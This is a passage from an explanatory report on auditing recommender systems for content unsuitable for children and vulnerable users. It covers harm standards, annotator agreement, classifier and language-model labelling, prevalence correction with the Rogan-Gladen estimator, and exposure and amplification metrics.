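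Separating the two kinds of video would not solve the whole problem. In *Ask the expert*, DeJong (2026) introduces TikTok video research led by psychologist Blair Burnette of Michigan State University and warns that recovery content may itself expose vulnerable users to harmful material. A sincere account of recovery might include, for example, old photographs or target weights that another viewer treats as a goal. A label based on the speaker's intentions would not reflect the effect on that viewer.

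The effect can also vary for the same person. In *Impact Ambivalence* (2023), people with eating disorders said food content both supported their recovery and made their disorder worse. Some used cooking videos or broadcasts of people eating to ease their symptoms. One participant returned to such videos to calm their hunger, but then ate a lot even when already full. Eleven participants had tried to reduce or end their exposure to food media, some using controls such as YouTube's "Not interested" button.

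An interview study described in Loughborough University's *How social media draws vulnerable users back to eating disorder content* also found that supportive and potentially harmful posts often appeared in the same scrolling session. Participants followed recovery accounts and blocked distressing material, yet many felt that recommendations kept introducing weight-loss and fitness posts. Some believed this mixture had contributed to setbacks. The findings are self-reported, and the university stresses that they do not show that particular content leads directly to relapse. They are still good evidence that an audit can't judge such posts without considering who sees them.

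One option is to let each person's feedback set the standard, as De Toni and colleagues did with users' reports on Kuaishou. This respects individual differences, but people have to see something unwelcome before they can report it. Another option is to make the standard depend on the person's condition. *First, do no harm* (2026) simulates users in a mental-health crisis. Around 10% of a conventional recommender's top ten items were harmful however vulnerable the user became, while a system called RankAid removed harmful items as vulnerability rose. The simulation shows that such a standard can be programmed, but a real service would have to estimate a user's mental state, and a wrong estimate could leave someone unprotected or hide material they wanted.

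### Harm by accumulation

A set of items can be harmful even when each item is harmless on its own. One video about losing weight may do a 14-year-old no harm, but a feed made up mostly of such videos could make it seem that everyone diets. Recommenders look for similar items, so they can repeatedly show a child the same kind of material and little else. Gómez and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre list over-exposure among the risks that recommenders pose to children, and European regulators have also raised concerns about repeated exposure.

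A count of unsuitable items will miss this kind of harm. Suppose two teenagers each see 50 videos, all of which comply with the platform's rules and suit their age. One sees 3 weight-loss videos and the other sees 35. An audit that judges each video separately will report zero unsuitable items for both. To tell the feeds apart, the auditor needs a rule for the whole sequence, such as a limit θ on the share of videos about one topic:

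share = (videos on the topic) / (all videos shown in the period)

The sequence fails if share > θ

The shares are 3/50, or 0.06, for the first feed and 35/50, or 0.70, for the second. With θ at 0.3, only the second feed would fail. The auditor also has to choose the time period, because 35 videos in an hour may affect a viewer differently from 35 spread over a month.

Any particular value of θ is hard to justify. A limit of 0.3 might be too high for someone recovering from an eating disorder and pointless for videos about football. Repetition can also be good for children. Gómez and colleagues note that young children are inclined towards repetition, and want evaluators to balance this against children's rapid development. Watching the same cartoon every morning does not necessarily harm a toddler. The limit should therefore apply only to topics where there is some reason to expect repetition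 to do harm, and the auditor should publish results for several values of θ.

### Specifying the children, the recommender and the harm

Ungruh and Pera propose examining the children, the recommender and the harm together. The claim that "recommenders harm children" is too vague to test. A researcher could instead study how misinformation in recommended books affects children aged 3 to 5. The results may differ for films, because young children find pictures easier to understand and might absorb false claims more readily. Older children may be better able to question them.

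Age alone is not enough to judge how an item will affect a child. Ungruh and Pera note that the effects of violent media can also depend on a child's past experiences, aggressiveness and social environment, and on how strongly the child identifies with a violent character. This is a strong reason not to treat any rating as a measure of harm to an individual, but accounting for these differences would make audits much larger. Four age groups, four kinds of media and five harms give 80 combinations even without them. Ungruh and Pera offer their account as a starting point and do not measure any of these effects.

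The framework by Gómez and colleagues covers more of the evaluation. They reviewed research on children and recommenders and identified four dimensions that an evaluator should consider:

- The component is the part of the system under examination, such as the data, the algorithm or the screen design.
- The stakeholders are the people and organisations with an interest in the result, including children, parents, teachers, companies and policymakers.
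- The methodology covers both the measures and the way of collecting evidence, such as a survey, an interview or an analysis of behaviour.
- The temporal scale runs from a single session to effects that may last into adulthood.

For the 14-year-old's films, an auditor might examine the algorithm's list, ask parents and teenagers to judge a sample of it, and repeat both steps after several weeks of viewing. Using more than one method helps because each has known weaknesses. Gómez and colleagues cite work suggesting that children are unlikely to give reliable ratings when they have to weigh several factors, and that parents inaccurately estimate how long young children use mobile devices.

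The framework is most useful for finding gaps in an audit. An auditor using it would see that counting R-rated films in one list misses both accumulation and the teenager's views. It does not determine whose view should prevail when stakeholders disagree, and Gómez and colleagues acknowledge that protecting children online can conflict with supporting their participation. In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) argue that the people affected by a recommender should help to design and evaluate it, because otherwise its designers decide what counts as good. In a content audit, teenagers and people with eating disorders would then help to write the standard as well as test it.

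### How strict a standard should be

A strict standard reduces the risk of missing a harmful item, but it can treat very different children alike. Ungruh and Pera use "children" for everyone up to 18, in line with UNICEF, and a rule written for a 6-year-old would be too restrictive for a 17-year-old. Their tastes differ too. *Leveraging children's music preferences to enhance the recommendation process* found that primary-school children preferred joyful lyrics in simple language, while older children preferred songs that expressed sadness or anger. An audit that counted every sad or angry song as unsuitable would penalise a service for giving teenagers music that may matter a lot to them.

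Standards also depend on the culture that produced them. American film ratings reflect American views about sex, violence and swearing, and a family elsewhere may judge the same film differently. Heijne's programs recognised inappropriate language only in English, so they could pass an abusive song in another language. Heijne also warns that biases in the training data may lead such programs to disproportionately label certain genres as inappropriate.

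The most serious objection to a strict standard is that it can remove information young people need. A rule against sexual content could hide advice on contraception or a film about a gay teenager coming out, and a rule against any mention of eating disorders would hide material that supports recovery. *Eating disorders and social media*, by the British eating-disorder charity Beat, says that there is a lot of harmful content online but that social media can also help people find a community and recover. An audit can measure this problem by listing material that should remain available and counting how much of it the recommender withholds.

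A recommender does not always have to leave out an unsuitable item. University of Technology Sydney's *Censorship or sensible?* describes a long tradition of altering pop songs for children and families, including Australian television performances with cleaned-up lyrics. A music service could recommend a clean version to a younger listener, although some people would regard that as censorship too.

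Kovacs and colleagues oppose outright bans on sensitive content and distinguish it from material such as hate speech, which most researchers treat as bad for everyone and try to suppress. They add that content warnings come from the communities that use them, so the warnings are more a tool for choice than for censorship. On this view, an audit should count recommending a film in which a dog dies as a failure only when the viewer has asked to avoid such content.

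This is a good standard for adults' sensitivities if the labels are accurate and the service respects people's choices. It is less suitable for items that are harmful to almost anyone, and young children can't be expected to choose all their own protections. Parents can make some of those decisions, but a teenager may have good reasons to seek health or identity information that a parent would block. A fixed age limit gives a 16-year-old no more say than a 6-year-old, so a fair standard would give children more choice as they grow older.

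Even adults may want different things on different days. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may ask a service to hide food videos and then search for them during a strong urge. An auditor who treats the search as the person's preference will count the videos as good recommendations, while one who relies on the earlier request will count them as failures. The earlier request is probably the better standard, since the person made it to protect themselves at such moments, but they should be able to withdraw it once the videos are no longer dangerous for them.

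## Labelling items with people, metadata and classifiers

Before counting unsuitable items, an auditor needs a label for every item, based on the written standard. One person can watch the ten films recommended to the 14-year-old and label them by hand. With 10,000 short videos, the auditor will probably rely on existing information about the videos or on a program that labels them, and mistakes in either will affect the count.

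| Method | What it reads | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human coders | The whole item | Days of work for a few hundred videos | Disagreement over borderline items |
| Existing metadata | Titles, tags, ratings, creators' declarations | Almost nothing | Misses items with missing or misleading information |
| Trained classifier | The inputs its designers chose | Thousands of labelled examples, then little | Fails on items unlike its training examples |
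| General multimodal model | Text, speech transcripts, images or video | Often less than a cent per video | Misses harmful items and refuses some explicit ones |

### How far human coders agree

Coders, also called annotators, can consider context and irony, but they are slow. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, recruited two native speakers in each of three countries. Each pair labelled 100 TikTok videos as harmful or not harmful, using 13 categories that followed TikTok's rules, which took each coder about five days. The pairs agreed on 80.3% of the 300 videos and settled the other 59 in joint sessions.

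Coders would agree on some videos even if they guessed. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two coders, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The overall kappa here was 0.54, which implies chance agreement of about 57%. That is plausible, because two people who each marked a random third of the videos as harmful would agree on about 56% of them.

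Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when harmful items are rare. If two coders each marked a random 2% of 10,000 videos as harmful, they would agree on about 96% of the videos because both would leave most unmarked, but their kappa would be 0.

Agreement also depends on which items researchers keep. In *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019) sorted YouTube videos into four groups: suitable for children aged 1 to 5, disturbing, restricted and irrelevant. "Disturbing" videos target young children but contain material such as sexual hints or frightening scenes. Two of the researchers and one of 76 students labelled each video. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, was 0.60, while the two researchers alone reached 0.69. They then dropped the 4% of videos on which all three coders disagreed, leaving 4,797. The dropped videos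 were presumably among the hardest to label, so a program tested on the rest has an easier task than it would on YouTube.

Training can raise agreement considerably. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied videos involving teenagers on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai. The coders tested the categories on 200 videos, revised the definitions and met every week, and kappa rose above 0.90. This shows that they applied the rules consistently, but they could also have agreed this closely if the rules were mistaken.

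### One vote or a majority

When coders disagree, researchers need a rule for combining their votes, and the choice can change the result several times over. Xue, Nishimine and colleagues (2025), in *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms*, analysed 4,492 short videos from TikTok, Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts. The videos came from an experiment by Hilbert, Cingel and colleagues (2025), *#BigTech @Minors*, which used accounts that behaved like 8- and 16-year-olds. A team of 32 coders had judged the videos on three questions:

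- Is the video child-directed, meaning clearly intended for children?
- Is it problematic, meaning unsuited to children under 13 by the standards of American film ratings, for example because of nudity or violence?
- Is it mentally distressing? Examples are videos that imply "there's something wrong with you" or invite viewers to compare themselves with others.

Coders gave a 1 if the feature was present and a 0 if it was absent or unclear, and the video's score was the average of these ratings. Xue and colleagues placed a video in a category if its score was above zero, so a 1 from one coder was enough.

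By that rule, 719 videos were child-directed, or 16% of the total. But the average child-directed score across all videos was only 0.04, so each of the 719 had, on average, the votes of about a quarter of its coders. With that average, at most 8% of all videos (0.04 / 0.5) could have had at least half the votes, or about 9% if the average was rounded down. A rule requiring half the votes would therefore have labelled at most about 400 videos as child-directed.

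The same reasoning applies to the other two categories. Their average scores were 0.16 and 0.17, so at most about a third of the videos could have received half or more of the votes in each category. Among the videos with usable captions, the one-vote rule classed 39% as problematic and 50% as mentally distressing.

An invented example shows why the rules differ so much. Suppose 20 of 1,000 videos are harmful and three coders independently label all 1,000. Each coder has an 80% chance of recognising a harmful video and a 5% chance of wrongly marking a harmless one as harmful.

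| Rule | Harmful videos counted | Harmless videos counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one vote | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| At least two votes | 18 | 7 | 25 |

The one-vote rule finds nearly every harmful video, but its total is eight times too high. It is useful for choosing videos to inspect more closely, and it may suit harms that only some people notice. For example, a coder who has had an eating disorder might recognise a dangerous video that two others miss. A majority rule is usually safer for estimating prevalence, the share of items that are harmful or unsuitable. An auditor can easily publish both counts.

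### Darker videos and three forms of harm

Xue and colleagues also wanted to know whether unsafe videos, meaning problematic or mentally distressing ones, look and sound different. They used software to measure what they describe as 16 audiovisual features, although their table lists 18. The features cover:

- the picture: brightness, colour saturation, warmth of colour and visual complexity
- the editing: the number and length of shots
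- the sound: loudness, tempo and how bright or bass-heavy it is
- the faces: their number, time on screen and estimated age, and six expressions such as fear and happiness

They then ran a linear regression for each category to estimate how the coders' average score changes with each feature when the other features and the video's length stay the same. The regressions used the averages themselves, so these results don't depend on the one-vote rule.

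Child-directed videos tended to be brighter, more saturated and visually simpler. They also tended to have more faces, which were younger and more fearful. Problematic and mentally distressing videos were darker and less saturated, with fewer happy faces. Problematic videos also had warmer colours, and distressing ones had older faces. Unsafe videos were darker on TikTok and YouTube Shorts, but on Instagram most of the associations were weak or absent.

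Of the 719 videos labelled child-directed, 259 (36%) were also labelled unsafe, and these tended to have a faster tempo than the safe ones. The one-vote rule affects this percentage twice, since one coder's vote was enough to label a video child-directed and another's was enough to label it unsafe.

Xue and colleagues suggest that platforms could use such features to help find unsafe videos, though not as the only criterion. Many harmless videos are also dark, and the paper's evidence is weaker than it appears. A machine-learning model predicted the coders' problematic scores with a mean squared error of 0.000035, or a typical error of about 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is implausibly precise for a model given only features like brightness and tempo. The paper doesn't describe a test on videos outside the training data, so the model may largely have memorised the scores.

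Unsafe videos were not especially popular. Child-directed videos had more views, likes and comments, while mentally distressing ones had fewer views and likes. Problematic videos showed no significant difference.

The researchers ran a topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation, on the captions of the unsafe videos to find out what the videos were about. The model finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and the researchers then name each group.

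| Problematic (651 captions) | Share | Mentally distressing (833 captions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion and self-advertisement, often sexual | 53.9% | Fear-inducing content | 54.3% |
| Crime, violence and emotional trauma | 20.9% | Celebrities and influencers | 17.3% |
| Offensive humour | 15.6% | Luxury lifestyles | 16.0% |
| Pranks and games | 9.5% | Mental health | 12.5% |

The group names fit the captions only loosely. The leading words in the mental-health group include "train", "cars" and the name of a driving game, and one sample caption for luxury lifestyles advertises braided hair. The percentages are therefore only a rough guide to what the videos show.

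Xue and colleagues derive three forms of harm from these topics. Explicit harm comes from openly inappropriate content, such as nudity. Implicit harm comes from material presented as entertainment or advertising, such as true-crime clips and dark humour. Unintended harm comes from ordinary or well-meant videos, for example when an account of depression distresses a viewer who is struggling. The distinction is useful for writing a standard, since coders who look only for nudity and violence will miss much of the implicit and unintended harm. But the study did not measure viewers' reactions, so it can't show that these videos caused harm.

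### Labels from existing metadata

Metadata is information that accompanies an item, including the age ratings and content warnings discussed earlier. In *Keep It PG or Let It Go?*, a master's thesis at Delft, de Water (2025) used metadata such as titles, descriptions, tags and view counts to predict whether YouTube videos suited young children. This takes little computation because the metadata already exists and no program has to process the video or sound.

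YouTube also asks uploaders to declare whether a video is "made for kids", a flag it introduced after a settlement with American regulators over children's privacy. An auditor can read the flag for free, but it records the uploader's opinion. Some uploaders disguise unsuitable videos as children's content. The "Elsagate" videos, for example, put popular characters such as Elsa and Spider-Man into violent or sexual scenes.

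Disguises of this kind make titles and tags unreliable. Among the Elsagate-related videos that Papadamou and colleagues labelled, 82.6% of those with "spiderman" in the title were disturbing, but the same characters also appeared in the titles of suitable videos. Disturbing videos had a higher proportion of likes than suitable ones, which the researchers took as a sign of manipulation. They concluded that no single piece of metadata clearly identifies a disturbing video. De Water's classifier was also unreliable. It rated some inappropriate videos as suitable with high confidence, so an auditor who hand-checked only its uncertain cases would miss them.

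### Classifiers trained on labelled examples

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples and then labels new items. Papadamou and colleagues built an influential early classifier for children's videos. It used a video's title, tags, thumbnail and statistics, such as its length and number of views, but not the video itself. It assigned the correct label out of four 64.0% of the time. Using the thumbnail alone gave 63.6%, so the other information added very little.

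The researchers then merged the labels into "appropriate" and "inappropriate", and accuracy rose to 84.3%. That is only 12.4 percentage points better than approving every video, since 71.9% of them were appropriate.

Later work looked beyond single videos and used more kinds of input. *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022) looked for channels that share disturbing videos. It gives examples that were still online in May 2022, two years after the original dataset was published.

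Zhou and colleagues took Qwen3-VL-8B, a general Chinese model that processes text and images, and trained it further on labelled videos. Its input was the title, a transcript of the speech, any on-screen text and one frame for every two seconds of video. On a test set in which half the videos were harmful, it classified 94.3% of all videos correctly and caught 92% of the harmful ones. On 1,000 videos from live feeds, its accuracy was 96.8%. These results are far better than the 2019 detector's, but the two were tested on different videos and used different definitions.

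### Language and multimodal models as labellers

A general multimodal model, which accepts images or video as well as text, can label items from a written definition without further training. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) tests GPT, Gemini and Llama models this way on videos that advertisers might consider unsafe. The approach suits auditors because they can change the standard by rewriting the definition.

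Saffari and Pierri compared four such models with their coders' agreed labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best. Its agreement with the coders, measured by kappa, was 0.17 with only the caption and a transcript, 0.38 with the full video, and 0.42 with eight frames plus the text. The eight-frame version also cost about half as much as the full-video version. Running both versions on a sample of the collection cost about $50 for more than 10,000 verdicts, or roughly half a cent each.

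The errors were substantial. On the 290 videos with usable results, the eight-frame version did as follows:

| | Coders: harmful | Coders: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Model: harmful | 52 | 24 |
| Model: not harmful | 48 | 166 |

The model missed nearly half the harmful videos. It chose the same main category as the coders for only 15 of the 52 videos that both labelled harmful, so its counts for particular harms are less reliable than its overall total. It found 60% of the harmful videos in the Italian sample but only 33% in the French one.

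In the larger sample, Google's safety system refused about 1.1% of the videos. Refusals were most common for searches about nudity and sexually suggestive content, so leaving out the refused videos lowers the count of such items. An auditor can avoid this by having people label the refused videos.

Zhou and colleagues also found that general models missed many harmful videos. GPT-4-Turbo caught 17% of them and Claude Opus 4.1 caught 31%, compared with 92% for the model the researchers had trained. Newer models have since overtaken all the general models in both studies, so these figures show how particular models performed, not the limits of the approach. They do show that an auditor has to test the chosen model on the standard and videos used in the audit.

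A model can also label an item correctly for a poor reason. *HarmVideoBench* (2026) argues that models can pass ordinary tests by using superficial shortcuts, and tests them with 4,137 questions about what 1,379 videos show and mean. Other tests cover new material, such as the AI-generated children's videos in *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (2026).

### How classifier errors distort prevalence

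Even a good classifier can give a badly wrong estimate of prevalence. The size of the error depends on the classifier's sensitivity (also called recall), the share of harmful items it flags, and its specificity, the share of harmless items it leaves unflagged.

Suppose 2% of 10,000 recommended videos are harmful, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
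|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 6.7% of the videos, more than three times the true share of harmful videos. Only 180 of the 670 flagged videos, or 27%, are harmful. Harmless videos are so much more common that wrongly flagging 5% of them produces more flags than there are harmful videos.

If the two rates are known, an auditor can work backwards. Let p be the true prevalence and q the share flagged. The flagged items are the harmful ones that the classifier catches plus the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

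q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, the true 2%. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator. It comes from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, a 1978 paper on tests for disease.

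A classifier can overcount or undercount, depending on prevalence. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to labels from language models and shows the prevalence at which overcounting becomes undercounting. The classifier in the example overcounts when prevalence is below one third and undercounts when it is above. For Gemini's error rates in the TikTok test, the turning point is about 21%.

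The correction makes a large difference to the findings on Douyin and Kwai. The classifier flagged 6.11% of 168,165 recommended videos, and Zhou and colleagues report this as the prevalence of potentially harmful videos. But it had also flagged 3.43% of the harmless videos in their test. With those rates, the formula gives:

p = (0.0611 − 0.0343) / (0.92 − 0.0343) = 0.030

The corrected prevalence is about 3%, half the published figure. The error rates from the 1,000 live-feed videos would reduce it to about 2%.

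The paper reports that 96% of the videos flagged in its test were harmful, but half of all the test videos were harmful. If only 3% of videos were harmful, fewer than half of the flagged videos would be, because there would be far more harmless videos to flag by mistake for each harmful one.

### When the correction fails

The formula is undefined when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the classifier is then as likely to flag a harmless item as a harmful one, so its flags carry no information. When the sum is only slightly above 1, the formula divides by a very small number, which magnifies errors in its inputs. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting this denominator, known as Youden's J, alongside any corrected estimate. J is 0.85 in the worked example but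 only 0.39 for Gemini on the TikTok videos.

The formula can also give an impossible result. If the classifier in the example flagged only 4% of the videos, the corrected prevalence would be −1.2%, because false alarms alone should come to about 5%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the formula to reviews of scientific papers, sets such results to zero. A negative result can arise by chance in a small sample, but it may also mean that the error rates are wrong for these items. Saffari and Pierri collected twelve groups of videos before searching for harmful content. In six of them, Gemini flagged less than 13% of the videos, which is roughly its false-alarm rate in their test. It probably made fewer false alarms on those feeds than on the test videos.

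If a classifier flags nothing, there is no flagged share to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem with a language model that checked an automated customer-service agent, and concludes that a flagged share near zero reveals little about the true share.

The most common difficulty is uncertainty about specificity. In the worked example, a specificity of 94% instead of 95% would lower the corrected prevalence from 2% to 0.8%, and 96% would raise it to 3.1%. Auditors rarely know specificity that precisely. The published rates for the Douyin and Kwai classifier match a test in which it flagged six of 175 harmless videos. That result is consistent with a false-alarm rate from about 1.5% to 7%, so the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from zero to about 5%.

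Error rates may also change from one collection to another. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when prevalence changes, provided the classifier's errors depend only on whether an item is truly harmful, but this condition often doesn't hold. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) discusses the problem for ready-made classifiers that researchers apply to new platforms.

Comparisons between groups are particularly vulnerable to wrong error rates. Suppose children and adults both receive 2% harmful videos, but the classifier's specificity is 95% on the adults' videos and 92% on the children's, perhaps because it flags cartoon fights as violence. An auditor who corrects for the classifier's errors using 95% for both groups will report 2% for adults and 5.5% for children. In Fiedler's test on biology questions, using the same error rates for two language models led to a confident conclusion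 that the better model was worse.

### Why auditors should check unflagged items

Many auditors will be tempted to hand-check only the flagged items, since most of the harmful ones should be there. That shows how many flags are false alarms, but not how many harmful items the classifier missed. To estimate prevalence, an auditor needs random samples from both groups:

p = (share flagged × harmful share of flagged items) + (share unflagged × harmful share of unflagged items)

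In the worked example, this is 0.067 × 0.269 + 0.933 × 0.0021, which again gives 2%. The method works without assuming that error rates from another collection still hold. The coders should see the two samples mixed together, without the classifier's verdicts, so that the verdicts don't influence them.

Papadamou and colleagues used a program to imitate a young child clicking at random through YouTube's recommendations. Their classifier flagged 338 of the roughly 177,000 videos encountered, or 0.19%. The researchers inspected all 338 and found that 84.6%, about 286, were disturbing. They also inspected 300 of the 176,619 unflagged videos and found that 1.6% were disturbing, which suggests that the classifier missed many more disturbing videos than it caught.

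The paper describes this as "only 1.6%", but 1.6% of 176,619 is about 2,800 videos. By this estimate, the classifier missed roughly ten times as many disturbing videos as it found, and the true prevalence was closer to 1.8% than 0.19%. Its recall on these videos was about 9%, compared with the 89% reported for the original test. The estimate is rough because it rests on only about five videos out of 300. Allowing for chance, the classifier could have missed between about 1,000 and 6,800 videos, but even the lowest figure is more than three times the number it found.

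A sample of unflagged items has to be fairly large to be reassuring. If an auditor checks 300 and finds none harmful, the true share of harmful items could still be as high as 1%. In the worked example, the classifier caught 180 harmful videos and could have missed up to 93 more at that rate. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks.

When harmful items are rare, a small hand-labelled sample can give a more precise estimate of their prevalence than a corrected classifier. Suppose the auditor labels 500 of the 10,000 videos at random and finds 10 harmful. That sample alone gives a prevalence of 2%, with a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. If the auditor uses the same 500 labels to estimate the classifier's error rates and correct its 6.7% figure, the margin is about 2.3 points by the standard formula that Lee and colleagues use. The classifier is still useful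 for finding examples of harmful videos.

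## Measuring how much unsuitable material a recommendation list contains

Once the items have labels, an auditor can count the unsuitable ones in a list and turn the count into a score. Researchers have proposed several such scores, which can differ widely for the same list.

Suppose the 14-year-old has watched 20 films, 6 of them R-rated, and the service recommends 25 more, 11 of them R-rated. The other films in both groups are PG-13 or milder. The list is realistic, since Ungruh and colleagues give 11 unsuitable items in 25 as their example for 16-year-olds in the anime data.

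### Five scores for one list

In the formulas below, Lᵤ is the list that user u receives, |Lᵤ| is the number of items in it, and Hᵤ is the user's history.

Felfernig, Garber and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainability Evaluation Metrics for Recommender Systems*, define the harmful item exposure rate (HIER). It pools the lists of all users:

HIER = Σᵤ (harmful items in Lᵤ) / Σᵤ |Lᵤ|

The auditor needs a set of harmful items but no information about the users. If one of the 25 films recommended to the teenager belongs to that set, the rate is 1/25, or 4%. Adding every R-rated film to the set would raise the rate to 44%, but it would also be 44% if the same list were shown to an adult.

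Audience Label Exceedance (ALE), from Ungruh and colleagues, does depend on age:

ALEᵤ = (items in Lᵤ with an audience label above u's age) / |Lᵤ| = 11/25 = 0.44

A user's score can change on a birthday even if the list stays the same. The anime data include exact ages, and Ungruh and colleagues treat R-rated items as suitable from 17, so the teenager's score would drop to zero at that age. MovieLens puts all under-18s in one group, so in that dataset they count R-rated films as unsuitable for 17-year-olds too.

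Their other score, Audience Label Difference, compares the list with the user's history, one label at a time:

ΔALᵤ(R) = (share of R in Lᵤ) − (share of R in Hᵤ) = 0.44 − 0.30 = +0.14

The share of R-rated films is 14 percentage points higher in the recommendation list than in the history. The differences for all labels add up to zero, so the combined share of films with milder labels is 14 points lower in the list.

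Kovacs and colleagues divide instead of subtracting. They designed Warning Amplification@k for content warnings, but it works for any label:

WA@k = (share of R in the top k) / (share of R in Hᵤ) − 1 = 0.44 / 0.30 − 1 = +0.47

Finally, De Toni and colleagues use the share of items that the user has flagged:

flagged share = (items in Lᵤ that u has flagged) / |Lᵤ|

If the teenager presses "Do not recommend" on a gory film and a dull romance in a list of 25, the share is 2/25, or 8%. Flags are rare, so this score needs a lot of data. A user who flags one video in a thousand would produce, on average, one flag in 40 lists of 25. Users also can't flag items they never saw, so treating those items as acceptable makes the score too low.

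| Score | Result for the teenager | What the auditor needs to know about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful item exposure rate | 4% | Nothing |
| Audience Label Exceedance | 44% | Age |
| Audience Label Difference for R | +14 points | History |
| Warning Amplification@25 for R | +47% | History |
| Share flagged | 8% | Feedback on the items |

All of these scores depend on how many items have labels. Felfernig and colleagues define label coverage as the labelled share of the catalogue, but the labelled share of the recommended items matters more here. In the MovieLens data, 9.6% of the films have no rating. If three of the teenager's other 14 films were unrated, the true exceedance could be from 44% to 56%, and the auditor should report both limits.

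### Differences and ratios

A difference and a ratio can rank two cases in opposite orders. If one child's share of R-rated films rises from 5% to 12% and another's from 60% to 72%, the first child's increase is larger as a ratio (140% against 20%), but the second child's is larger as a difference (12 points against 7). The difference is easier to interpret as exposure, because 12 points in a list of 25 films means three more R-rated films.

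Ratios are also awkward to average. Suppose one child's share doubles from 10% to 20% and another's halves from 20% to 10%. Their amplification scores are +100% and −50%, which average +25%, although the average share is 15% before and after. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios avoids this, because a doubling and a halving then cancel out.

Labelling errors also distort ratios more than they distort differences. The classifier from the earlier example has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. If 2% of the videos in a user's history and 4% of the recommended videos are harmful, it flags 6.7% of the history and 8.4% of the recommendations. An auditor who doesn't correct these figures will report amplification of 25% when the true figure is 100%. The difference shrinks much less, from 2 percentage points to 1.7.

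### Choosing a baseline

Any claim of amplification requires a baseline. In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) argue that no baseline is universally correct or neutral, so researchers should state which one they used and preferably try several.

The table compares the teenager's list with four baselines. The catalogue figure comes from the anime data, where 12.65% of items are R-rated, and the figure for the most popular films is invented.

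| Baseline | Question it answers | R-rated share of baseline | Teenager's list (44%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's history | Does the system recommend more R-rated films than the teenager has chosen? | 30% | 47% higher |
| Catalogue | Does it recommend more than the service's stock would suggest? | 12.65% | 3.5 times as high |
| Random lists | Does it recommend more than chance would? | 12.65% on average | 3.5 times as high |
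| Most popular films | Does personalisation add R-rated films to what everyone would get? | 56% | 21% lower |

One auditor could therefore report that the service amplifies R-rated films by 47%, and another that personalisation reduces them by 21%. Both would be right, but a parent would still want to know that 11 of the 25 films are unsuitable.

A catalogue baseline depends on what the service stocks. In MovieLens, 43.31% of films are R-rated, so the same list would contain almost exactly the expected share. A service could improve its score by adding more R-rated films to its catalogue, without changing any child's recommendations. Random lists match the catalogue's share on average, but a single random list of 25 from the anime catalogue could easily contain anywhere from zero to six R-rated items. An auditor should therefore average many random lists.

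In the anime data, a most-popular list would probably contain more R-rated items than a random one, because these items accounted for 27.15% of interactions, more than twice their share of the catalogue.

The user's history is the most personal baseline, but earlier recommendations partly shape it. If the teenager watches 20 more films and 9 are R-rated, the R-rated share of their history rises to 15/40, or 37.5%. Another list with 11 R-rated films would then score only +17%, although it is no more suitable than the first.

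On social networks, comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one shows whether ranking adds unsuitable posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) makes this comparison for Twitter. However, a chronological feed is a poor baseline if it is full of spam, and the paper notes that Twitter's chronological timeline is open to a kind of spam that the engagement-based one is not.

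*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) compared X's For You feed with its chronological Following feed. For You includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so a difference between the feeds could come from which posts were considered as well as from how they were ranked. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of ranking by having each method reorder the same 30 YouTube recommendations.

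Auditors can also compare an account's feed with what the same account received before the feed adapted to it. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) uses the share of videos on a topic in that early period as a baseline. This share varied between runs, so the study also uses a fixed rate for each topic and shows the range between the two. Publishing a range makes it harder for auditors to choose the baseline that gives the result they prefer.

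Comparing a list with a well-chosen baseline does not prove that the algorithm caused the difference. Stray and colleagues define relative algorithmic amplification as the change in what people see under one algorithm compared with another, while their behaviour stays the same. They recommend counting impressions (the times a user saw an item) because likes and shares depend more on the user. They also want researchers to state the period covered, since users in some experiments took three to six months to adapt to a new algorithm.

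An auditor needs no baseline for items that are harmful to almost anyone. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* describes the amplification of overtly harmful content as undesirable in an absolute sense. A video that coaches viewers to starve themselves is no more acceptable because the catalogue contains many like it. The same reasoning applies to age limits, so an audit of children's recommendations should report exceedance first and use baselines to investigate the cause.

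### When the baseline is zero

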